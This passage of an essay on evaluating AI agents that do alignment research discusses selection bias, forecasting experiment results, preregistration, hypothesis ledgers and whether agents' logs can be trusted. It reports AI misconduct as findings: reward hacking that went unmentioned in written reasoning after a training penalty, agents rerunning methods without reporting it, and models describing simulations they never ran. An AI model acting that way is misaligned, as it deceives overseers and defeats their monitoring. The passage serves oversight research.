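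Both studies score lowest on heuristic power. The first quarter of an August run produced about 80% of its final score, and most runs then refined one kind of method. On Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, twelve agents searched for a week and found their best method on the third day, and none of their next 112 submissions replaced it. Twelve submissions in that run scored higher than the winner, but all made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that bigger gains were possible but that the agents found them only by making the model refuse more. An agent with a strong central idea might have suggested a way to avoid that trade-off.

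The development notes from April are more encouraging. Agents that had no fixed workflow often tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before committing more resources to it. They could also examine the training records of a failed run, find a faulty setting and try again, whereas a search guided only by scores might have abandoned the whole direction. Wen and colleagues say they did not check these observations at full scale.

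### Evidence from other studies

An earlier Anthropic agent came closer to testing a theory. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, gave it one example of bad behaviour and had it generate hypotheses about which kinds of request would provoke more. The agent set aside the hypotheses that differed most from the rest as a test, then trained the model on examples from the others. On an independent benchmark, sycophantic answers fell from 68% to 42%. The fix worked much less well on a Llama model, which lost general abilities so easily that the agent used 85% of its training data to protect them. The agent also chose which hypotheses to set aside, so it had some control over how hard its test was.

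Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on a published set of anti-sycophancy examples, and it became more sycophantic. In August, nearly all the sycophancy methods built on the paper that introduced those examples, although they used the target model's own answers. The agents made less progress on sycophancy than on any other failure. The models and training differed, so these results do not show that the approach was at fault, but an overseer could reasonably have added a run that had to start from a different approach.

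Little work has come from outside Anthropic so far. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol to restore the safety of a Gemma model that had been stripped of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The agent could score its attempts on 338 questions as often as it wanted, but had to commit to one attempt before the other 337 questions were used to test it. This is stricter than the April study, where the agents could keep returning to the test set. However, both sets of questions came from the same two collections, so a good result on the second set would be weak evidence that the model is safe in unfamiliar situations.

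*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, particularly in supplying ideas. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from human ideas, possibly because their agents already had benchmark scores to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces a test of whether research agents can pinpoint the cheating in a piece of work, and current agents do not do this well enough.

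*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the April environment to study how agents influence each other. Two agents have different research directions, and each can sway the other only through the findings it posts on a shared forum, including which results it reports and how promising it makes its own direction sound. If agents can persuade each other this way, their agreement on a method is weaker evidence that the method is good.

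### Is hill-climbing a research programme at all?

One could object that Lakatos's criteria do not apply to this work. A research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers are committed to keeping, and the agents had none. On jailbreaks, they switched to another kind of training as soon as it scored higher. That is sensible engineering, and an engineer can show that a technique works without a theory. Meehl made the same exception for fertilisers and drugs.

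Others who write about automating alignment make similar distinctions. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical and conceptual research from direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. Most of what the August agents did fits this last description. In *can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "number-go-up" tasks from empirical research that resembles normal science, and considers the number-go-up tasks easier to evaluate. Wen and colleagues have a related worry that future agents rewarded only for outcomes may produce ideas that people cannot verify, and that science would then be "merely hill-climbing".

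Some of the agents' methods do rest on a theory. The best one for deception starts from the claim that a small model has learned the truth but abandons it under pressure. In its frozen paper, the agent notes that the obvious fix, training the model to ignore pressure, might teach it to ignore every instruction added to a question. To prevent this, the method trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that it learns to respond to the statement's truth. The agent anticipated a failure and derived the remedy from its own diagnosis, which is what Lakatos meant by a positive heuristic. The agent also expected the method to leave the model's abilities intact, but the model's score for following instructions fell by roughly ten points. That drop is within the margin of error, but it doesn't support the agent's expectation.

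The human idea that did best on deception relied on the same diagnosis as the agent's idea and used much the same training. The diagnosis may be a good one, or the agent and the researcher may have drawn on the same papers.

The two views can both be right, because one applies to a single run and the other to the series of studies. A single 48-hour run is mostly engineering, and an overseer can judge its product by whether it works on unused tests. The series is a better candidate for a research programme. Its core assumption is roughly that scores on sufficiently varied tests can guide agents to real changes in a model's behaviour. The researchers kept that assumption after the April method failed in production, changed how they chose the tests, and got better results in August. On that evidence the series is modestly progressive, but the people running it supplied most of the ideas behind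 that progress.

An overseer could test an agent's theory by removing the part of the method that the theory says is essential. For the deception method, that means training one model on the matched pairs and another on the same number of unmatched prompts. If the theory is right, the second model should ignore harmless instructions more often. If both models do equally well, the method may still be useful, but the agent's explanation of it has failed the test.

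## What counts as a prediction when an AI can try thousands of options?

Le Verrier predicted that an unseen planet would be in one part of the sky, so he could not have picked a lucky guess from thousands. An AI agent has easier ways to get a prediction right. It can try many methods and report the one that worked, predict a result it may have read during training, or predict something almost anyone would expect. In each case, the prediction could easily have come true even if the theory behind it were false.

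### Picking the winner after the scores are in

Suppose that agents produce 150 methods and that all of them are equally good. Each method makes a model answer correctly 70% of the time, and the overseer scores each one on 200 test items. The scores will still differ by chance. Their standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. The best score has an even chance of falling below some level if each of the 150 scores falls below it with probability p, where

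p¹⁵⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.9954

On a normal curve, that level is 2.6 standard errors above the average, so the best method will typically score a little over 78%, 8 to 9 points better than it really is. The best of 10 methods would score about 75%, and the best of 1,000 about 80%.

A method chosen in advance would score that well only about once in 200 tries, but the best of 150 methods does so half the time. An overseer who sees the winning score and forgets the other 149 will therefore mistake an ordinary result for a very unlikely one.

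Testing the winner on 200 new items removes the bias. Nobody used the new score to choose the method, so the score will be 70% on average. It will still vary by about 3.2 points, and the overseer would need 2,000 items to reduce that to 1 point. The items have to be new because the first 200 may happen to suit the winner. The overseer also has to choose the winner before the new test, because using that test to pick the best of ten finalists would bring back a bias of about 5 points. Chen and colleagues used the Petri audit as their fresh test.

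Methods in real research are not all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of t and the standard error is s, the genuine share of the lead is on average

t² / (t² + s²)

When t and s are equal, half of the lead is luck. The bias is also smaller when the methods are near-copies tested on the same items, because chance tends to raise or lower their scores together.

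Current agents seem to pay less attention to this kind of noise than good human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at designing machine-learning experiments, with a separate AI agent doing the coding for everyone. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same score. But the strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An overseer could require agents to measure this variation before searching.

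### Results the model may have read

A language model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. A result that first appeared after that date is temporally new to the model, but it may not be new to a model with a later cutoff.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test around such a date. They showed an AI system two research ideas, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the underlying model. They trained the system further on 6,000 older pairs, and its search tool returned only papers from before the cutoff. The system chose correctly 77% of the time.

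Even with these precautions, a system might do well by choosing whichever idea looked more recent, because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats older ones. Wen, Si and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested the system on 35 ideas with unpublished results, and its accuracy was 63.6%. The lower figure might mean that leaked information had inflated the 77%, but the unpublished ideas may have been harder to compare, and there were few of them.

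Wen, Si and colleagues gave the same extra training to GPT-3.5, whose original training data ended in September 2021. Its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 52% to 77%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both better reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field. Comparing two copies of one model, trained on text up to different dates, would help separate these effects. Recent knowledge is a legitimate advantage, as it is for a human expert, provided it doesn't include the answer.

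People can often tell when they already know an answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked human participants to forecast 100 advances in AI that had already happened, and to skip any they recognised. The same instruction is less reliable for a model, which may have learned a result without being able to identify its source.

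The cutoff is also not enough for an agent that can search the web. In the August study, each agent read a literature survey and a leaderboard and made a new web search before every proposal. To show that a result is use-novel, an overseer needs a record of everything the agent saw, including search results, files, earlier scores and messages from other agents. Predictions about experiments that nobody has run are the safest, but even these may be so easy that getting them right is little evidence of progress.

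### How surprising was the result?

The overseer needs to estimate P(E|not-T), the probability of the result if the agent's theory is false. One way is to ask independent forecasters, who could be people or AI models, before the experiment. The overseer shows them the plan for the experiment but not the theory, and asks how likely the predicted result is. If the theory has not occurred to them, their average answer is roughly P(E|not-T).

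If the forecasters do know the theory, their answer already includes the possibility that it is true. The overseer can correct for this:

P(E|not-T) = [P(E) − P(E|T) × P(T)] / P(not-T)

In the earlier sycophancy example, the theory had a prior probability of 0.2, and a large improvement had a probability of 0.9 if the theory was true. Suppose forecasters who share those beliefs put the overall chance of a large improvement at 0.26. Then P(E|not-T) is (0.26 − 0.18) / 0.8 = 0.1, and observing a large improvement raises the theory's probability to 0.69. If they put the overall chance at 0.82, P(E|not-T) is 0.8, and the same result raises the theory's probability only to 0.22.

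AI systems for scientific discovery already use a related measure. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) repeatedly asks a language model how likely a hypothesis is, before and after showing it the result, and rewards the search when the result shifts the model's estimate. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that if the model's starting estimates stay fixed, a result can count as surprising even though it follows from something the system discovered earlier. In one setting, this was true of 25% of the hypotheses counted as surprising.

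Forecasters can be much more accurate when they have seen the results of past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model predicts the effects of changes to AI training and inference by comparing its ranking of the changes with the real one. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, the model averaged 0.51 across five research settings when it saw no earlier results and 0.77 when it saw records of past experiments in the same setting. Forecasters should therefore have the same records as the agent. Otherwise, a result that is easy to predict from those records could look to them like a bold prediction.

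### How well can anyone forecast AI experiments?

Forecasters who are only guessing will answer about 50% to any yes-or-no question, so an overseer can learn little from that answer about how risky the prediction was.

Human experts did no better than guessing in one test. Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 natural language processing researchers and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs of ideas. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the specially trained AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human figure to 60%, but those researchers were selected after their scores were known. Standard models without the extra training also scored close to chance.

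Newer models do better without special training, at least on ordinary machine-learning problems. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to solutions for eight past data-science competitions. Five models then predicted how much each change would raise or lower the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69%, but its predictions explained only 13% of the variation. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. That is reassuring if the forecaster and the agent are copies of the same model, although they would still have the same gaps in knowledge.

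Bansal and colleagues report that all the models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But this comparison starts from the results that turned out to be large, and any sensible forecaster will look too cautious about those. An overseer has to start from the forecast. The slope of Opus 5.5's predictions against the results was 0.61, and dividing R² by that slope gives the slope in the other direction:

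0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8

For every point of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change was therefore about 0.8 points on average. By this measure, its forecasts were slightly too extreme.

A theory that correctly predicts a training run will fail has passed a harder test than one that predicts a smooth curve will continue. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*) showed forecasters the first fifth of a model's training run and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth curves, the strongest language models did at least as well as the best curve-fitting method, but no method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail.

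The study closest to alignment, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested predictions of whether training a model on a given dataset would significantly increase some kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. Leading models did poorly when simply asked. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A purpose-built forecaster did much better. It combined an AI auditor's reading of the training data with information such as how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in the past. Given one case that led to misbehaviour and one that did not, it assigned the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best model that was simply asked.

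In the original test set, misbehaviour increased in only about 22% of cases. An overseer with no better forecaster could use that figure as a rough P(E|not-T) when an agent predicts an increase on a similar dataset. The prediction would then have about a one in five chance of being right even if the agent's theory were false. A prediction of no increase would be right about 78% of the time without any theory, so correct predictions that a training method is harmless deserve little credit. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and models may behave differently in open conversation.

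### What advance registration did in psychology

A forecast is useful as evidence only if nobody can change it or quietly drop it after seeing the result. Agents can write such forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. Psychologists have registered predictions in advance for more than a decade, but they still disagree about what this achieves.

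The strictest form is the registered report. Reviewers assess the question and methods before the study begins, and if they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*). *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Excluding direct replications of earlier studies, the figure for registered reports was still only 50%, according to the paper's preprint.

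The 96% rate of positive results is too high to come from a complete record of fair tests. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only about 80% of the results would be positive. Many failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until they got a positive result.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the format itself. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers may test riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish their paper whatever the results. The format may also attract researchers who were already careful. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 studies that were preregistered without a promise of publication to 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was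 almost the same, at 69% and 68%.

One explanation is that writing down a plan changes little unless someone also promises to publish the result. But the two comparisons are not directly equivalent, because Van den Akker and colleagues counted many hypotheses per paper, not just the first, and their preregistered studies had larger samples, which makes true effects easier to detect. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review presented at a psychology conference in June 2026, found that the evidence was still limited. The Center for Open Science has announced a randomised trial, which could separate the effect of the format from the effect of who chooses it.

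The frozen papers in the August study resemble ordinary preregistration more than registered reports, because the leaderboard still promoted whichever method scored highest. To get closer to a registered report, an overseer would have to keep every forecast and judge the agent on all of them. Otherwise an agent could register 1,000 predictions that each had a 1% chance of coming true, then draw attention to the ten or so that did.

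The Brier score is one way to prevent this. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An agent that gave each of those 1,000 events a probability of 0.9 would score about 0.80, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. An agent that gave each one its true probability of 0.01 would score about 0.01.

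### Judging claims by attempts to refute them

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) go further than registration and propose a "falsification-first standard" for claims that researchers reach with AI agents but without new experiments. A result would be incomplete without the best available attempt to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis would also have to suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose a mistake. Journals would ask for a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to break it.

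To show the problem, Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first agent found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

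The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent reported finding no effect, but it had used a less precise analysis. An agent making a good attempt at refutation should have noticed this, because a null result is not evidence against an effect that the analysis could not have detected.

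Fa and Culjak argue that scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but that doing so took too much time. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the most relevant objections just as easily. They cite POPPER, an AI system that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and combines the results to limit the risk of accepting a false hypothesis. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in a fraction of the time. However, POPPER only analyses existing data, and Fa and Culjak think agents must eventually design new experiments as well.

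Alignment researchers have an advantage here, since an agent can train another model and observe what happens. But testing a claim about training usually takes another training run, and testing whether it holds for a much larger model may cost more than the original research. Someone also has to decide what each failed check means.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose that a claim is true and that each check has a 5% chance of wrongly going against it. With 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one does so is

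1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An overseer who rejected every claim that failed a check would throw out almost two-thirds of the true ones. The overseer would avoid most of these mistakes by repeating a failed check on new data before rejecting the claim.

The agent may also choose easy tests, even if it doesn't intend to deceive, because a critic built on the same model can miss the same rival explanations. The overseer could have a different model choose the tests and ask independent forecasters how likely the claim would be to pass each test if it were false.

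Fa and Culjak base their standard on Popper, so Lakatos's objection to naive falsificationism applies if overseers use the standard to decide which ideas to drop. Prout's hypothesis, for example, would have failed every honest check against the atomic weight of chlorine for most of a century.

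## Can an AI's research log show whether it tests its ideas or protects them?

Suppose two AI agents each report a training method that halves deception on a held-out test, along with an explanation of why it works. The first agent ran five experiments that could have disproved its explanation, and the explanation survived. The second agent also ran five, but added an exception each time a result contradicted its explanation. The scores are the same, but the first explanation is a better guide to what will happen on the next model.

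Historians often can't tell these cases apart, because scientists publish few of their failures. An AI agent works through software that can save every message, command, file and score. From such a log, an overseer could extract:

- each hypothesis, with its date and the result that would count against it
- every test, including any that the agent left out of its final report
- every failure, and what the agent changed in response
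- whether each change added or removed testable content

It takes some judgement to tell whether a revision adds content to a claim or removes it. Suppose an agent claims that a method works on all chat models. Limiting the claim to large models removes content, because a failure on a small model no longer counts against it. Adding that the method fails on small models restores some content, because a success there would now count against the claim.

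### What agents' reasoning looks like

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed agents' records in a similar way. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating molecules, mostly required the agent to follow a known procedure. In others, it had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected.

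The researchers then took a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and quoted a passage to justify each label. It also linked steps to each other, for instance a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers could then search the resulting graphs for patterns.

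| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and ignores it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. An agent whose first idea is right has no refutation to respond to, so the share of refutations that led to a revision would be more useful to an overseer. Agents ignored evidence most often in the routine procedures (82% of traces), where skipping over an intermediate result may do no harm. But they also ignored evidence in 60% of traces for the tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses, and 63% of those traces contained an untested hypothesis.

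The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, human annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. However, evidence counts as ignored when no link leads onward from it, so any links the model missed would inflate the 68%. An agent may also have taken a result into account without saying so.

The models tested are a bigger limitation. Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also labelled traces, including some of its own. All three models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. In the weak-to-strong study, for instance, newer agents reportedly often tested an idea's main assumption first.

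Ríos-García and colleagues also concluded that a better scaffold, the software that prompts the model and connects it to tools, would not fix the problem. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, and neither made the agent keep a list of its hypotheses.

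### Can language models update their beliefs correctly?

An agent might fail to revise a belief because it can't work out how much the evidence should change it, or because it never tries. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested the first possibility. The researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and told the model each class's starting probability and how the results depended on the class. After each experiment, the model stated new probabilities, which they compared with those given by Bayes' rule.

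Models that had to answer immediately gave the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent would have. When three of the newer models could reason in writing first, their answers were nearly exact, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent throughout.

A harder version had no exact solution and required a simulation. The models identified the need for one, but when they couldn't run code, they sometimes reported output from simulations they had not run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a suitable simulation and did as well as the ideal agent. A log's description of a computation is therefore weak evidence unless the log also contains the code and its output.

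Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. Someone who gives an event a 0.6 chance of happening and a 0.5 chance of not happening will accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose money. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke some consistency rule more than half the time. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in three of 30 cases and Gemma in one. An agent that works for days across many conversations will therefore probably need a single written record of its beliefs, which it reads before changing any of them.

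These results make it less likely that current models ignore evidence because the arithmetic is too hard. They do not show that an agent will update its beliefs without being asked. The researchers also supplied the probability of each result under each hypothesis, which an alignment researcher would have to estimate.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes software that makes an agent keep such a record. Under the paper's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction, a starting probability and the reasons for that probability. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence. The registry accepts the verdict "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it marks the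 hypothesis "dormant" and explains why.

The registry is append-only, meaning the agent can add entries but can't edit or delete them. Each entry also contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain of codes. Someone who controlled the whole registry could recalculate the chain, so an overseer should regularly save the latest code somewhere else.

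Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions in materials science, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.5. Each question was which crystal structures a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for a family of compounds, and why. For one family, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then looked elsewhere and found an exception that became part of its final rule.

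All three final rules combine a main pattern with special cases, so they could easily be products of exception-barring. The best evidence against this is that the agent checked each rule on compounds it had not examined when forming it. But the rules describe the machine-learned model and may not hold for real materials.

The researchers also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent that had the same language model, goal and computing tools, with three runs of each. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's steps, and none of its steps were belief updates. With the protocol, 78% of the moves that followed a piece of evidence were belief updates. This difference is partly built in, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison also covers only how the agents worked, not how accurate their answers were. In one run with the much weaker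 GPT-4.1, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any of the results as evidence.

Across the three questions, every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested its favourites severely enough to overturn them.

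The thresholds themselves explain part of the pattern. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(E|T) / P(E|not-T)

The table gives the average starting probability for three kinds of hypothesis and how strong the evidence would have to be for each verdict. Evidence of "2 to 1" is twice as likely if one side is right as if the other is.

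| Kind of hypothesis | Starting probability | To reach "supported" | To reach "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.35 | 7.4 to 1 in favour | 2.2 to 1 against |
| Refined from an earlier one | 0.70 | 1.7 to 1 in favour | 9.3 to 1 against |
| Merged from several | 0.81 | None | 17 to 1 against |

The average merged hypothesis started above the threshold for support, so even a fair agent should overturn only a few of its favourites. If 15 independent hypotheses each had a well-judged probability of 0.8, about three would be false, and the chance that all 15 were true would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. A perfect record is more likely than that for merged hypotheses, because they share evidence with their parents and so tend to succeed or fail together. With only 10 to 20 hypotheses per question, the data are too few to show whether the agent tests its ideas or protects them. An overseer could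 get better evidence by having a different model choose the tests for any hypothesis above 0.7, or by planting a plausible hypothesis known to be false and seeing whether the agent rejects it.

The registry also makes it possible to check the probabilities of merged hypotheses. A merged hypothesis that keeps everything its parents claimed can't be more probable than its least probable parent. In one run, a claim with a probability of 0.83 went into a rule that finished at 0.96. If the rule still makes that claim in full, later evidence must have raised the claim's probability to at least 0.96.

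The other check concerns how the agent treats unwelcome results. A computed result can change a hypothesis's probability only if the agent certifies it as trustworthy, so the agent could protect a hypothesis by refusing to certify the results against it. Those results stay in the registry, so an overseer can compare how often the agent certified favourable and unfavourable results. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing self-certification with automatic checks or an independent auditing agent.

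### Can a log be trusted?

A log contains both automatic records, such as the commands an agent ran and the scores it received, and text the model wrote about what it was doing. The text is easier to read than the records, but much easier to fake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this method misses some cases and might not keep working.

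Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable record of what it does. In one small training run, which did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

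Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Hacks that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% drop in hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

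The same thing could happen to a hypothesis log. If an overseer rewards agents for logs full of bold predictions and frank admissions of failure, the agents may learn to write such logs whatever they did. This is a problem for Ríos-García and colleagues' proposal to use their framework to train models on the reasoning process itself. Rewarding the tests an agent ran should be safer than rewarding its description of them, although an agent could still collect the reward by running easy tests.

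Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that several ordinary features of model development made models better either at solving problems without writing out their reasoning or at controlling what they write. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has seen similar changes in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

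An overseer can protect against some of this by comparing the agent's log with the automatic records. If the computing cluster started 14 training jobs and the agent logged only 12, someone should find out what happened in the other two. This comparison would reveal unreported reruns of an unchanged method, the most common kind of cheating in Anthropic's August study. The records must come from a system the agent can't alter.

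An overseer can judge a repair to a claim without knowing the agent's motives. The overseer needs only the old claim, the new claim, the predictions and the results, all with dates. Automatic records can't show why an agent chose one test over another, and a dishonest agent could still choose convenient claims and predictions to register.

### A sample ledger entry

The entry below describes an invented case. A model changes its correct answer in 60% of conversations in which a user confidently repeats a false claim several times. An agent proposes an explanation for this and then revises it three times. The percentages in the table show how often the model changes its correct answer.

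| Version | Claim | Prediction registered before the test | Result | Testable content | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model treats a confident tone as evidence | Below 30% when the user repeats the claim in a neutral tone | 55% | First version | 0.40 → 0.08 |
| 2 | Version 1, but only for mathematics questions | None | Already known: 25% on the mathematics questions in the first test | Removed | No change allowed |
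| 3 | The model treats repetition as evidence, whatever the tone | Above 50% after three neutral repetitions, below 30% after one confident statement | 58% and 22% on new questions | Added | 0.30 → 0.79 |
| 4 | Version 3, and it does not matter who repeats the claim | Above 50% when a document repeats the claim and the user states it once | 24% | Added | 0.50 → 0.11 |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, with each prediction assumed to have a 90% chance of coming true if the claim was right. Independent forecasters estimated that, if the claim was wrong, the chance was 20% for versions 1 and 4 and 10% for version 3.

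Version 2 is the protective move. It predicts nothing new, which makes it ad hoc₁. The agent also gets no credit for the 25%, because it got the idea for the restriction from that result.

Version 3 offers a new explanation that accounts for why changing the tone made so little difference, and it makes a risky prediction that succeeds. At 0.79, it is still just short of the protocol's threshold for support. It also doesn't explain why the model gave in less often on mathematics, so the ledger should list that as an open problem. Otherwise the agent could quietly drop the one thing version 1 got right.

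Version 4 starts at a probability of 0.50, below version 3's 0.79, because it claims more. Version 4's failure also lowers the probability of version 3 to about 0.63, because one of the ways version 3 could have been true is now unlikely. The agent's final paper might describe only version 3 and its successful test. A reader of the ledger would also know that the agent had tried two other explanations and that version 3 had already failed to extend to documents.

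## Why is alignment a hard case for these criteria?

A log can show that an agent tested its explanation honestly, but the agent can only test it against results that somebody can obtain. In alignment, the most important result is often how a system more capable than today's behaves when its failure would do serious harm, and nobody can safely obtain that result. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute build a general argument on this problem. They don't discuss Lakatos, but their argument also applies to his criteria.

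They imagine a laboratory that uses each generation of AI agents to study the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

Some alignment research is "crisp", meaning that experts reliably agree on the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. The rest is "fuzzy", because nobody can say exactly what makes an answer good. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their examples include deciding what a measurable result implies about a property nobody can measure, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share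 errors. Steering a body of research, as the overseer must, is also a task of this kind.

An agent that learns these tasks from human approval will also learn people's errors, and reviewers who make the same errors won't notice them. The final assessment could then pass careful checking and still be badly wrong. Human research has this weakness too, but agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This argument assumes that agents don't deliberately sabotage the research. Sabotage would make all of these problems worse.

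### Progress on the proxy

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. For example, a new drug can be tested directly on patients, which may kill them, or safely in a petri dish, where the results may not carry over to people. Researchers who want to make AI more productive have many options in between. They can train a system to make money in a virtual trading account, then in a real one, then by running a company, and most mistakes will only cost money. In alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned, and the safe tests are all much less direct.

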